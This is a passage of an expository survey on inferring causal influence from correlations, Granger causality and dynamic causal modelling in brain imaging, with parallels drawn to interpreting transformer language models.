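In words, one compares cases that have the same value of Z, then averages the results over the values of Z, weighting each value by how often it occurs. In the attention example, Z is the brain state, and comparing cases within each state gives the correct positive effect. Mehler and Kording accept the criterion but point out that Z would contain millions of neurons for many questions in neuroscience.

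Often a researcher has only an imperfect measurement of the confounder. Let C have variance 1 and drive two units that do not interact:

A = C + *e*₁, B = C + *e*₂,

where each *e* is independent noise with variance 1. A and B have variance 2 and covariance 1, so they correlate at 0.50. Adjusting for C leaves only *e*₁ and *e*₂, and the correlation falls to 0. Now suppose that the researcher recorded C′ = C + *e*₃, a copy of C with added noise of variance 1. Half the variance of C′ comes from C, so adjusting for C′ removes only half of the shared covariance. The covariance falls from 1 to 0.5 and the variances from 2 to 1.5, which leaves a correlation of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

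More data of the same kind would not change the 0.33. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (2012) explains that adjusting for a noisy measurement leaves the back-door path open at any sample size. Measuring C several times per sample would help. Adjusting for *k* measurements with independent noise leaves a correlation of 1/(*k* + 2), so eight measurements reduce it to 0.10.

In this example, the imperfect adjustment moves the answer in the right direction. Peña (2021), in *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, traces the general idea to Greenland, who argued in 1980 that adjusting for a noisy copy gives a result between the unadjusted and the true one. Peña also works out conditions under which the adjustment does bring the estimate closer to the true value. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*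 (2024) notes that earlier proofs cover several realistic settings. These results require the error in the copy to be unrelated to A and B once C is fixed. Head movement in a scanner breaks that condition because it disturbs the signals from many regions at once.

Reid and colleagues base their reply to Mehler and Kording on the value of such partial improvements. They argue that any narrowing of the set of likely causal graphs is progress, and compare it to the early evidence for natural selection, most of which was ambiguous when each piece was considered alone. They concede that unmeasured confounders are the worst case and that whole-brain imaging probably misses some, but maintain that accounting for the recorded ones still improves causal inference.

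Adjusting for a recorded shared cause often helps, but not always. Suppose that C drives A and B upwards, while an unrecorded D drives A upwards and B downwards, all with unit weights and unit noise. The two influences cancel, so A and B have a correlation of 0, which is correct because neither affects the other. After adjustment for C, the correlation is −0.50. Mehler and Kording are therefore right to call the general claim speculative, although adjustment does harm here only because C and D have opposite effects on the correlation.

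Reid and colleagues also suggest combining partial correlation with plain correlation. Partial correlation removes false connections that come from recorded common causes, but it creates a false connection between two independent units that both drive a third. If E = A + B + noise, then A and B have a correlation of 0, but their partial correlation after adjustment for E is −0.50, because when E is high, a low A makes a high B more likely. They propose deleting any connection that appears in the partial correlations but not in the plain ones. Among three units, only the arrangement A → E ← B produces this pattern, so it also identifies the directions of the connections.

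Inferring that A influences E requires having recorded every common cause, because an unrecorded input that drove both would produce the same pattern. Reid and colleagues describe another failure, in which two unconnected units share a cause and also drive a common target, so both kinds of correlation show a connection between them. For such cases they recommend algorithms that search for the causal graph most likely to have produced the data, but they add that these algorithms need further validation.

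### Explanation without influence between regions

Functional connectivity may help explain brain phenomena even if it never shows which region influences which. Kostić and Khalifa (2025), in *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?*, defend this view against the philosophers Carl Craver and James Woodward. Craver objects that a functional graph cannot explain anything because its nodes are not working parts of the brain and its edges are only correlations. Kostić and Khalifa answer that a correlation can help explain something even when neither correlated variable causes the other. For example, high winds that coincide with dry weather explain a wildfire, although the wind did not cause the dry weather.

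Kostić and Khalifa's main example is an EEG study of epilepsy patients who were starting or tapering off anti-epileptic drugs. The researchers averaged the synchrony between all pairs of electrodes and found that it fell in patients who responded well to the drugs and rose in those who responded badly. In a computer model with 128 units, the link between synchrony and seizures held whether the change came from stronger connections or from a property of the local tissue. Kostić and Khalifa conclude that excessive synchrony across the brain causes seizures, and they count the drug as an intervention on synchrony. Their conclusion does not require any electrode's signal to influence another's.

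The argument separates two claims that critics tend to treat as one, but the epilepsy case has a confounding problem of its own. A drug that calms neurons could reduce synchrony and seizures separately, and synchrony would then be a symptom. Woodward similarly regards functional connectivity as an effect of the underlying neural activity and wiring. Settling this would require changing synchrony while leaving the drug's other effects in place. Kostić and Khalifa explicitly do not assume that regions with high functional connectivity influence each other, so their defence does not support reading edges as influence.

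### The complete earlier state of a transformer

Mehler and Kording allow that many of the methods they criticise make sense for a system that has been recorded exhaustively, and they name small animals and engineered systems as candidates. A language model meets this condition because anyone who runs it can save every activation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes neural networks as complete causal graphs, which fully account for how an input becomes an output. Some bias can remain even when the recording is complete.

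The architecture also provides a set of variables that satisfies the back-door criterion. For an attention head A in layer 5 and any component B in a later layer, the set consists of the vectors that enter layer 5 at A's token and all earlier tokens. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, and a head reads the stream at its own token and all earlier ones. Every arrow into A therefore comes from these vectors, so holding them all fixed blocks every back-door path from A to B. A cannot influence any of them, because its output goes only to later points in the computation.

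*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) proves that the residual stream vectors at all positions in any one layer together determine the model's prediction for the next token, though the vector at a single token is not enough.

In neuroscience such a set might include millions of unrecorded neurons, but in a transformer it is a block of numbers that a researcher can save to disk. The block is still large. In GPT-2 Small each vector has 768 entries, so the complete state for the last token of a 1,024-token text has about 786,000 entries. This state also determines the value of A, so A never varies between recorded runs that have the same state.

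### How prompts and missing components bring the confounder back

Researchers who compute correlations between components rarely adjust for anything close to the complete state. Li and colleagues call the input that heads share through the residual stream "the dominant artifact" in their data. They correct for the length of the stream's vector, and liken this to a common step in fMRI analysis that removes the average signal of the whole brain. But two tokens can have vectors of equal length that point in different directions and drive the heads quite differently. Length is thus a poor proxy for the confounder, and heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M still correlated strongly after the correction.

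Li and colleagues could not adjust for the full state by ordinary partial correlation, because they used 100,000 tokens and the state can have 786,000 entries. They also left out the MLPs, which contain about two thirds of the weights in each layer of GPT-2 Small. An MLP that drives two heads affects their graph in the same way that an unrecorded neuron affects a brain graph.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists common assumptions behind causal claims in the field. One of them, for activation patching, is that the chosen components account for all causal pathways. Reading a correlation graph causally would require assuming that nothing outside the graph drives two components inside it. This is very unlikely to be true of a graph that contains only attention heads.

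The prompt is a shared cause of all the components' activations. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) treats the inputs of a neural network as variables that do not cause one another but may share a hidden cause, the process that generated the data. For a text, that process includes the topic, the language and the author's style. An article about football contains "goal" and "referee" because of its topic, so components that respond to the two words will correlate over a corpus even if neither component affects the other.

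A researcher wants to know whether a component A in layer 10 influences a component B in layer 20. The corpus is half computer code and half English prose. An MLP in layer 3 detects code, and its output raises both components, so that each averages 3 on code and 1 on prose. Within each kind of text, A and B have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. The kind of text corresponds to C in the earlier example, and the numbers are the same, so A and B correlate at 0.50 over the whole corpus. If the researcher recorded only attention heads, the data don't include the MLP. One of the recorded heads may also respond to code, but less reliably. If it amounts to a copy of C with noise of variance 1, adjusting for it leaves a correlation of 0.33, and A and B still look connected.

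The correlation can even have the wrong sign. Suppose that A suppresses B, so that raising A by 1 lowers B by 0.5, but the code detector raises B enough to keep B's averages at 3 and 1. If the remaining variance in B is 1, A and B correlate at 0.24 over the mixed corpus and at −0.45 within code alone. A researcher who relied on the mixed corpus and steered A upwards to strengthen B would weaken it.

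Using only code would remove this confounder but leave others, such as the programming language or whether a line is a comment. To study neurons, Aertsen and colleagues repeated the same stimulus and subtracted the stimulus's share of the correlation. This method would not work on a model because, while a neuron responds a little differently each time, a model produces the same activations whenever it reads the same text, so the subtraction would leave nothing.

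Consistency across texts also doesn't show that a correlation reflects influence. Zheng and colleagues averaged the correlation graphs of two Qwen2.5 models over a large corpus and selected the 50 neurons with the most connections. Nearly 40 of these were hubs in the graph of every passage. A handful of unusual texts therefore can't explain the correlations, but a shared input built into the architecture could, because it is present in every passage.

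Prompts can also differ in ways that the researcher did not intend. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave models 817 questions, each followed by true or false answers from a standard test set, and built a correlation graph for each question-answer pair. For more than 80% of the questions, graphs for two true or two false answers were more alike than graphs for a true and a false answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model's units coordinate differently when it hallucinates. But the models were reading the answers, not producing them, and true answers to the same question are likely to share wording. This shared wording could explain the difference in the graphs even if the model's components interact in the same way.

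Filtering prompts by the model's output creates a false dependence even between components that share no cause. Suppose A and B are each active on a random half of the prompts, independently of each other, and the model refuses whenever at least one is active. A researcher who studies only the refusals discards the prompts on which both were inactive. In the remaining prompts, B is always active when A is not, and half the time when A is, so the two correlate at −0.50, as if each suppressed the other.

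## Delays, temporal order and the direction of influence

A researcher who found a correlation of 0.50 between two regions could not tell which one drives the other, even after ruling out every confounder. Neuroscientists often try to infer the direction from timing, because a cause comes before its effect. A popular method is Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger developed in the 1960s.

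### Prediction from the past

Granger causality measures how much the past of one signal improves the prediction of another beyond that signal's own past. To test for an influence of A on B, a researcher fits two regressions. The reduced regression predicts B from its own last *p* values, and the full regression adds the last *p* values of A:

*B*ₜ = Σₖ *a*ₖ *B*ₜ₋ₖ + *u*ₜ

*B*ₜ = Σₖ *a*′ₖ *B*ₜ₋ₖ + Σₖ *c*ₖ *A*ₜ₋ₖ + *v*ₜ

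The residuals *u* and *v* are what each regression fails to predict. The measure is the log ratio of their variances:

*F*(A → B) = ln [ var(*u*) / var(*v*) ].

If A's past adds nothing, the variances are equal and *F* is 0. Swapping A and B gives *F*(B → A), and many studies report the difference between the two values. If the researcher has recorded other signals, including their past in both regressions adjusts for them as possible shared causes.

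Suppose that A is noise with variance 1 and no memory, and that B copies A one step later with some noise of its own, also of variance 1:

*B*ₜ = *A*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ.

B's own past doesn't help predict B, so var(*u*) is 2. Adding A's past to the regression leaves only *e* unexplained, so var(*v*) is 1 and *F*(A → B) is ln 2, or 0.69. B's past contains no information about A's next value, so *F*(B → A) is 0 and the method gives the right direction.

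Transfer entropy, the information-theoretic version of Granger causality, is the amount by which A's past reduces uncertainty about B's present, given B's past. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, compare Granger causality and transfer entropy to correlation and mutual information, respectively. Unlike transfer entropy, Granger causality in its usual form assumes linear relationships. For signals with a joint normal distribution, the two measures are equivalent, and *F* is twice the transfer entropy. The transfer entropy in the example is therefore 0.35 nats, or half a bit.

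### How a slow blood response reverses the direction

fMRI records blood, and blood responds later in some regions than in others. Suppose that the scanner shows B immediately but shows A two steps late, so that the recorded value of A at time *t* is really *A*ₜ₋₂. The recorded value of B one step earlier was *A*ₜ₋₂ + *e*ₜ₋₁, a noisy preview of what the scanner is about to show for A. Adding B's past now halves the variance of the error in predicting A, from 1 to 0.5. *F*(B → A) is 0.69 and *F*(A → B) is 0. These are the same two numbers as before, with the direction reversed.

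A slow response does less harm if it only smears neural activity over the following seconds. The recorded past then keeps all the information about past activity, so perfect data would still give the right direction. *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2017) cites a 2013 study by Seth and others, which found that Granger causality is invariant to the haemodynamic response but not to taking fewer samples. A pure delay, as in the example, reverses the direction even in perfect data, because the driver's latest activity has not yet reached the record. Pure delays are "nonminimum phase" mechanisms, which *Partial Directed Coherence and the Vector Autoregressive Modelling Myth and a Caveat* warns can confound the inferred connections.

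Real scans are also noisy, and noise alone can make one region appear to influence another when it doesn't. *On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors‐In‐Variables, Linear Transformations and Subsampling* presents a case in which B drives A and A has no influence on B. Adding measurement noise to B alone makes A's past useful for predicting B, because A's signal carries additional information about B's earlier activity. A region that drives another may therefore appear to be driven by it if the first region's signal is noisier.

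### The epileptic rats

In *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI* (2008), David, Guillemain and colleagues tested whether this matters in a living brain. They used a strain of rats, bred over 80 generations, that has absence seizures about once a minute at rest, lasting 20 seconds on average. Earlier recordings from inside the brain had shown that the seizures start in the part of the somatosensory cortex that serves the face. In unpublished experiments, injecting a nerve-blocking toxin there stopped the seizures. The researchers therefore knew the expected driver in advance, partly from an intervention.

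David and colleagues scanned six rats, taking an image every three seconds while electrodes on the skull recorded the seizures. They analysed the somatosensory cortex, the thalamus and the striatum. They also placed electrodes inside these regions in five other rats and recorded 72 seizures suitable for analysis.

The haemodynamic response was much slower in the cortex than elsewhere. Its width at half height was 21 seconds there, compared with 8.5 in the striatum and 7 in the thalamus. David and colleagues attribute this mainly to a near-failure of the feedback by which blood flow normally limits the widening of the vessels. As a result, the cortex, where the seizures started, was the last region to show them fully in the scanner.

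They computed Granger causality twice, once on the raw fMRI signals and once on estimates of the underlying neural activity. To get the estimates, they fitted a model of blood flow to each region to find the shape of its haemodynamic response, then removed that response from the signal by deconvolution. The numbers below are differences in *F* between the two directions, averaged over the group.

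| Pair of regions | Raw fMRI | Haemodynamic response removed | Electrodes inside the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and striatum | Striatum drives, 0.047 | Cortex drives, 0.017 | Cortex drives |
| Cortex and thalamus | No direction, 0.000 | Cortex drives, 0.032 | Cortex drives |
| Striatum and thalamus | Striatum drives, 0.011 | Striatum drives, 0.010 | No consistent direction |

In the analysis of the raw signals, the striatum appeared to drive the whole network, and the effect with the strongest statistical support (p < 0.001) was in the wrong direction. With the response removed, the cortex drove both other regions. This matched the electrical recordings, in which each spike of a seizure peaked in the cortex an average of 5.5 milliseconds before the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the striatum. A separate measure of directed synchrony also showed the cortex driving both.

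The agreement was not complete. In one of the five rats with implanted electrodes, the thalamus peaked 2.2 milliseconds before the cortex. The Granger results varied between the scanned animals, and not every connection was significant in every animal. Two of the three corrected effects had p-values just under 0.05, at 0.038 and 0.046, and the electrode recordings did not support one of these, from striatum to thalamus. The effects were also small. An *F* of 0.047 would mean that the other region's past reduced the variance of the prediction error by less than 5%. Dynamic causal modelling, which estimates the blood response and the connections together, also favoured the cortex in the group as a whole.

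Images taken three seconds apart probably didn't reveal an order that electrodes measured in milliseconds. A seizure takes about 1.5 seconds to spread from the cortex to the other regions, and a model fitted to the scans gave a similar delay. The experiment therefore concerns a slow, violent event with an unusually large difference in blood response. It clearly demonstrates that haemodynamics can reverse the inferred direction, but it is weaker evidence that deconvolution can recover the correct direction from an ordinary scan. In a healthy person at rest, no seizure marks when activity began, and neural delays are far shorter than 1.5 seconds.

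### Granger maps that follow the veins

Some researchers hoped that very large samples would make up for the slow, noisy signal. Webb, Ferguson and colleagues (2013) tried this in *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy*, using resting scans of 1,240 people aged 7 to 39. They divided the grey matter into 7,266 small regions and computed Granger causality in both directions between each region and each of 264 hubs of known brain networks, about 1.9 million pairs.

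In 26,602 pairs, or 1.4%, one direction was significantly stronger. When Webb and colleagues split the sample into halves of 620 people, the stronger direction was the same in both halves for all but four of these pairs. The regions also formed a single order, from "sources" that predicted the others to "sinks" that the others predicted, whichever brain network the hub belonged to.

The order followed the blood supply. Sources lay in the territories of the large arteries that enter at the base of the brain, and sinks lay at the brain's edge, beside the large veins that drain it. Webb and colleagues found this by overlaying the map on scans of the arteries of 33 other people and the veins of 34. They found the same pattern in one man scanned a hundred times, at rest and while watching cartoons, and in 80 people scanned every 0.72 seconds, at rest and during seven tasks.

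Their explanation is that the scanner detects oxygen in the blood, which carries changes in oxygenation downstream. A change near an artery appears seconds later in the veins, so past measurements of the upstream region predict later measurements of the downstream region without any signal passing between neurons. In a discussion that Poldrack, a brain-imaging researcher, posted on his blog, Peter Bandettini put delays due to veins at 1 to 4 seconds and those due to neurons at under 0.3 seconds.

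Deconvolution would not solve this problem, because it corrects for how a region's own neurons affect its blood, and here the change in the blood arrives from somewhere else. Webb and colleagues accept that regional differences in the haemodynamic response might contribute, but they think moving blood is the simpler explanation because the map closely matches the vessels. The problem affects the rat experiment less, because David and colleagues injected an iron-based contrast agent that made their signal depend on blood volume instead of blood oxygen.

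Researchers disagree about what the vein map means for Granger causality. In the same online discussion, Poldrack called the method useless for fMRI, while Vince Calhoun replied that it can still be informative if researchers keep in mind what causes the delays. Lag-based methods had already performed poorly in simulations. *The research progress on effective connectivity in adolescent depression*, a 2025 review, still describes Granger causality as widely used and lists the problem with blood flow among its limits. The vein map is a strong argument against treating reproducibility as evidence of neural influence, because blood vessels are in much the same place in everyone and adding subjects makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

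### The dispute over electrical recordings

Electrode recordings don't depend on blood flow, and Granger causality has a better reputation with them. In a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, Patrick Stokes argued that the method has serious faults even on clean, simulated signals. Stokes and Patrick Purdon published the argument in a journal in 2017, and two groups replied within weeks. The dispute was partly about how to estimate Granger causality and partly about what it means.

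The estimation problem comes from fitting the two regressions separately. Suppose three past values of every signal are enough for the full regression. When the researcher leaves A out, older values of B become useful because they carry information about A's past, and in general no finite number of lags is enough. Using few lags makes the reduced regression wrong and biases *F*, while using many adds so many coefficients that *F* varies greatly between recordings. Researchers often split *F* by frequency because brain signals are rhythmic, and there the errors produced false peaks and even negative values, though the true quantity can't be negative.

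Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, repeated the simulation, in which unit 1 drives unit 2 and unit 2 drives unit 3. Fitting the full and reduced models separately gave the errors that Stokes and Purdon had described. When they fitted only the full model and derived the reduced one from it mathematically, the estimates followed the true values closely and were negligible from unit 3 to unit 1, where there is no connection. Barnett and colleagues applied the same method to 10,000 simulated recordings of 500 time points each and got no negative values.

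Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, accepted that fitting a single model solves the problem and regretted missing some of the earlier work. They added that many analysts still fit two regressions, probably unaware of the danger. Barnett and colleagues answered that researchers had recognised the problem by 2006 and published remedies by 2008. The remaining disagreement is about credit, and anyone who uses current software can avoid the error.

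The argument over what Granger causality means began with a second simulation, in which a unit with a 50 Hz rhythm drives another whose own rhythm is set to 10, 30 or 50 Hz. The receiving unit behaves quite differently in the three cases, but Granger causality is the same in all three at every frequency, because it depends on the sender and the connection, not on how the receiver responds.

A small change to the earlier example shows why this matters. Let B also retain a fraction *g* of its previous value:

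*B*ₜ = *g* *B*ₜ₋₁ + *A*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ.

Both regressions include B's past, so both remove the term *g* *B*ₜ₋₁ completely. The residual variances are still 2 and 1, and *F*(A → B) is still 0.69, whatever the value of *g*. Suppose someone raises A by 1 for a single step. B rises by 1 for one step if *g* is 0, but if *g* is 0.9 it rises by 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, for a total of 10, even though *F* is the same in both cases.

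All three groups agree that the measure has this property. Faes and colleagues find it reasonable because the measure gives the share of the receiver's activity that comes from the sender. Multiplying that share by the receiver's own spectrum shows how much of each rhythm the sender accounts for. Barnett and colleagues say that Stokes and Purdon expected the wrong thing from the measure. They argue that Granger causality measures "directed information flow" and is a form of functional connectivity, and that someone who wants the mechanism should use a method such as dynamic causal modelling. The regressions behind Granger causality are generic prediction tools and do not represent a circuit.

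Stokes and Purdon replied that this distinction exists in the abstract but may not hold in practice, since researchers have to interpret their results and will tend to read "information flow" as mechanism. Mehler and Kording made much the same complaint about the word "flow". *Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram Reveals Abrupt Global Loss of Cortical Information*, a study of EEG under anaesthesia, suggests that "Granger precedence" might be a more accurate name.

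Defenders of Granger causality concede the critics' point about influence. If Granger causality is functional connectivity with a direction, as both they and Friston class it, then it does not measure how much B would change if someone changed A. The defenders are right that this is not a flaw in a measure of prediction. Barnett and colleagues list other open problems, including noise, sampling rates, outside inputs, and the assumptions that relationships are linear and that the signals' statistics stay constant over time.

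### The direction of influence in a transformer

A researcher who studies a language model knows the order of the computation, so they don't need to infer direction from timing. Each layer takes its input from the layer below. In models that generate text, a causal mask also sets each token's attention to later tokens to zero. On a fixed text, one component can influence another only if the second comes later in the computation and is at the same token or a later one. If a head in layer 5 and an MLP in layer 9 correlate, the MLP cannot be driving the head. During text generation, however, a late layer can also affect an early one at the next token, through the token that the model outputs. The saved activations have no delay that differs between components, no measurement noise and no gaps between samples, so the problem that made the striatum appear to drive the rats' seizures doesn't arise.

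The rule depends on the kind of model. BERT has no causal mask, so a word at the end of a sentence can alter the activations at the first word. *Visualising Information Flow in Word Embeddings with Diffusion Tensor Imaging* (2026) adapts a brain-scanning technique to estimate, from a language model's activations alone, how information spreads across tokens and layers. It states that adding words to the end of a sentence changes the representations of the first tokens. This is true of BERT but false for models with a causal mask, where the first token's activations don't depend on later tokens.

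Knowing which directions of influence are possible does not establish which influences exist. *InfoFlow* (2026) describes a transformer by the set of input tokens whose information remains accessible at each position and layer. These tokens are candidates for influence there. Suppose a head adds 2 to the first entry of the residual stream and a later neuron responds only to the second entry. The head comes first and has a path to the neuron, but has no direct influence on it. Order and correlation together do not establish influence either. In the earlier code detector example, a component in layer 10 had a correlation of 0.50 with one in layer 20 but did not influence it.

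Interventions confirm that a component's position in the network is a poor guide to its causal influence. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) fits an adjustable gate to the output of every attention head and sorts the heads into those that help with a task, those that interfere and those that are irrelevant. The order of the layers does not show which heads belong to which group. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues translated activations throughout a model into the words they favour, and found that the components where a behaviour was most visible were not necessarily those where intervening changed it most.

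Influence between distant layers is also easy to underestimate. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) starts by observing that, despite the residual stream, most transfer between layers seems to occur between neighbours. It assumes that once the activations of layer *l* + 1 are known, those of layer *l* add almost nothing about layer *l* + 2. This holds exactly for the complete state at all tokens, but layer *l* can still matter to layer *l* + 2 because its influence passes through layer *l* + 1, as in the chain from X to Z.

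### Tokens as a time series

Neuroscience methods are designed for signals that unfold over time, and a transformer has two possible time axes. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) uses the layers. It follows each entry of the residual stream up through the model and measures, for example, how far the vector moves from one layer to the next. The layers follow the order of the computation, but they suit Granger causality badly because its regressions assume the same coefficients at every step, while each layer has its own weights.

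The other candidate is the sequence of tokens. Zheng and colleagues describe a unit's activations over a passage as a time series, but they used it to compute correlations, not to infer direction from lags. Anyone who tried to infer direction this way would face several of the old problems.

Much of the influence in a transformer occurs within a single token position, as one layer passes its output to the next. This influence has a lag of zero tokens, so a regression on past tokens omits it. Influence between tokens goes through attention, and its lag depends on the text. A name may influence a pronoun three tokens later in one sentence and twelve tokens later in another, but the regression's coefficient for each lag is the same in every sentence.

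The false delay can come back as well. Let *x*ₜ be some property of the token at position *t*, such as whether it is a number, scaled to have variance 1 and unrelated from one token to the next. A component in layer 20 responds to the current token, with other influences of variance 1 added. A component in layer 2 reads from a head that copies information from the previous token:

layer 20: *L*ₜ = *x*ₜ + *e*ₜ, layer 2: *E*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁.

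The value of *L* at the previous token is *x*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ₋₁, and knowing this value halves the variance of the error in predicting *E*. Granger causality is 0.69 from layer 20 to layer 2 and 0 in the other direction, even though layer 20 cannot influence layer 2 on a fixed text. The attention head creates this false influence, as the slow blood response can in brain imaging.

A researcher would notice this error because the architecture rules out influence from layer 20 to layer 2. If the components' roles were swapped, so that layer 2 responded to the current token and layer 20 to the previous one, the method would report an equally false influence from layer 2 to layer 20. The architecture allows influence in that direction, so the researcher would have no sign of the error.

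Both components in this example respond to the text, which is the kind of outside input that Barnett and colleagues list as an open problem. *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) handles such inputs by giving them a separate term in the regression. This remedy is difficult to apply to a language model. If the term includes only a few measured properties of the text, the rest of the text remains a confounder. But the whole text up to a token determines every activation at that token, so if the term includes all of it, a sufficiently flexible regression would predict B perfectly with or without A. Both residual variances would be 0, and their ratio would be undefined. A linear regression would still leave a residual, but it would reflect the language model's nonlinearity, not independent noise in its components.

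Perhaps for these reasons, hardly anyone seems to have applied Granger causality or transfer entropy between the components of a trained language model. Most work from 2025 and 2026 combining these subjects measures something else. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) computes transfer entropy between layers, but in a different kind of network and with the course of training as its time axis. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) applies Granger's definition to tokens and concludes that a prompt Granger-causes the output at every step as long as the prompt is informative. It also notes Pearl's view that Granger causality is only associational. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tests the effect of language models on human writing. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with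 Language Models* (2026) has language models judge which of two event sequences causes the other, with Granger causality as a baseline.

The closest approach is *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025). It treats a model's activations as linear mixtures of hidden concepts and fits equations for how the concepts depend on one another:

*z*ₜ,ᵢ = Σ_τ Σⱼ *B*ᵢ,ⱼ,τ *z*ₜ₋τ,ⱼ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢ,ⱼ *z*ₜ,ⱼ + noise.

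Here *z*ₜ,ᵢ is the strength of concept *i* at token *t*, the coefficients *B* describe delayed effects from earlier tokens, and the coefficients *M* describe effects within the same token. Including *M* fixes one weakness of Granger causality, which has no term for dependence without a lag. The paper acknowledges that language models are not linear but defends the equations as a useful approximation.

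The coefficients may well describe how concepts follow one another in text. But even large coefficients are not influences between activations, because the concepts all come from the same layer, and when the text is fixed, an activation cannot affect others in its layer, even at later tokens.

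## Fitting a model of the system and reading connections from it

Researchers can apply correlation and Granger causality to almost any set of signals, but dynamic causal modelling (DCM) requires a model of how the signals arise. Researchers write equations for how one brain region drives another and for how blood flow turns that activity into an fMRI signal, fit the equations to a scan, and read the connections from the fitted values. Friston and co-workers introduced the method in 2003, and by 2019 their article had been cited more than 3,300 times, according to Bielczyk and colleagues. The closest counterpart in AI research is the attribution graph, whose connections researchers also read from a fitted substitute for the system.

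### The equations of a dynamic causal model

Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, give the standard equation for neural activity:

d*z*/d*t* = (*A* + Σⱼ *u*ⱼ *B*ʲ) *z* + *C u*.

Here *z* lists the activity of each region, and *u* lists the experimental inputs, such as a picture on a screen or an instruction to pay attention. The matrix *A* gives the strength of each connection when no input alters it. *B*ʲ gives how much input *j* strengthens or weakens each connection, and *C* gives how strongly each input drives each region directly. Researchers are usually most interested in *B* because it describes how connections change with the task.

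Suppose that a picture, *u*₁, drives region 1, and that attention, *u*₂, strengthens the connection from region 1 to region 2:

d*z*₁/d*t* = −*z*₁ + *u*₁

d*z*₂/d*t* = −*z*₂ + (0.4 + 0.3 *u*₂) *z*₁.

The terms −*z*₁ and −*z*₂ make activity die away once the input stops. While the picture is on the screen, region 1 settles at 1. Region 2 settles at 0.4 if the person isn't paying attention and at 0.7 if they are, because the connection has strength 0.4 in *A* and attention adds the 0.3 in *B*.

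Nobody observes *z* directly, so a second set of equations connects it to the scan. These equations model the haemodynamic response, from widening blood vessels to the changes in blood volume and oxygen that determine the fMRI signal. Each region has its own parameter values for some of these steps, so the model can attribute a late signal to a slow blood-flow response instead of late neural activity. Rosa and colleagues estimate only two blood-flow parameters per region and set the others to standard values, because the data could not determine all of them.

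*Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling* (Stephan, Penny and colleagues, 2010) explains that DCM for fMRI relies on when the experimental inputs occur and where they enter the network. It does not use the delays between regions, which are typically 10 to 20 milliseconds and too short for the scanner to detect. Without input, the standard equations predict a flat line, so the original method cannot analyse a resting scan, but later versions can do so because they add random fluctuations.

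The inputs give DCM an advantage over methods that only measure how signals vary together. The researcher decides when the picture appears, so showing it is an intervention, though on the person rather than on region 1 directly. If both regions respond, the picture influences both, but region 2 might get its signal from region 1 or by another route.

### Comparing models by their evidence

Researchers normally write down several models with different connections and fit each one. Before fitting, every connection strength has a prior, a probability distribution that is usually centred on zero. The data then shift and narrow this distribution. To compare the models, researchers use the model evidence, the probability of the data *y* under model *m*:

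*p*(*y* | *m*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *θ*, *m*) *p*(*θ* | *m*) d*θ*,

where *θ* stands for all the model's parameters. The integral averages over every parameter value that the prior allowed, not just the best one. It is usually too hard to compute exactly, so DCM software uses an approximation called the free energy.

This averaging penalises unnecessary connections. Suppose the prior for an extra connection spreads evenly from −1 to 1, and the model fits well only if the strength lies within an interval of width 0.1. Only 5% of the prior is in that interval, so the connection has to make the data more than 20 times as probable before the larger model has the higher evidence. The natural log of 20 is about 3, which is the difference in log evidence that Stephan and colleagues give as the usual threshold for strong evidence.

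### More models than anyone can fit

With *n* regions there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible directed connections, each either present or absent, which gives 2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ possible graphs, or 64 for three regions, 4,096 for four and 1,048,576 for five. Choosing where inputs enter and which connections they alter multiplies the number again. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI*, a 2010 study of Parkinson's disease, put the number of possible models for its four regions at about 10 billion, most of them implausible. It compared 48, at a time when published studies typically compared fewer than 15.

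*Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling* (2021) reports an exhaustive search that used high-performance computing to fit all 65,536 models in one set ten times. The results were made public so that others could develop better search methods. The paper notes that little was known about which search strategy works best.

Rosa and colleagues examined a shortcut that requires fitting only the full model, the one with every connection. To judge a model without a certain connection *θ*, the researcher looks at how plausible a strength of zero was before and after fitting:

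*p*(*y* | without *θ*) / *p*(*y* | full) = *p*(*θ* = 0 | *y*, full) / *p*(*θ* = 0 | full).

If the probability density at zero for a connection's strength was 0.4 in the prior and is 1.6 after fitting, the model without the connection has four times the evidence of the model with it. With DCM's approximations, this shortcut is exact for linear models but not for models in which inputs alter connections.

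In *Network discovery with DCM* (2011), Friston, Li and colleagues used this shortcut to search large sets of models. They also assumed that every connection runs in both directions, as most connections between cortical areas do. This assumption reduces the number of possible graphs for four regions from 4,096 to 64, but eight regions still allow 268,435,456. In a simulated network of four regions, they found that the true graph was the most probable of the 64.

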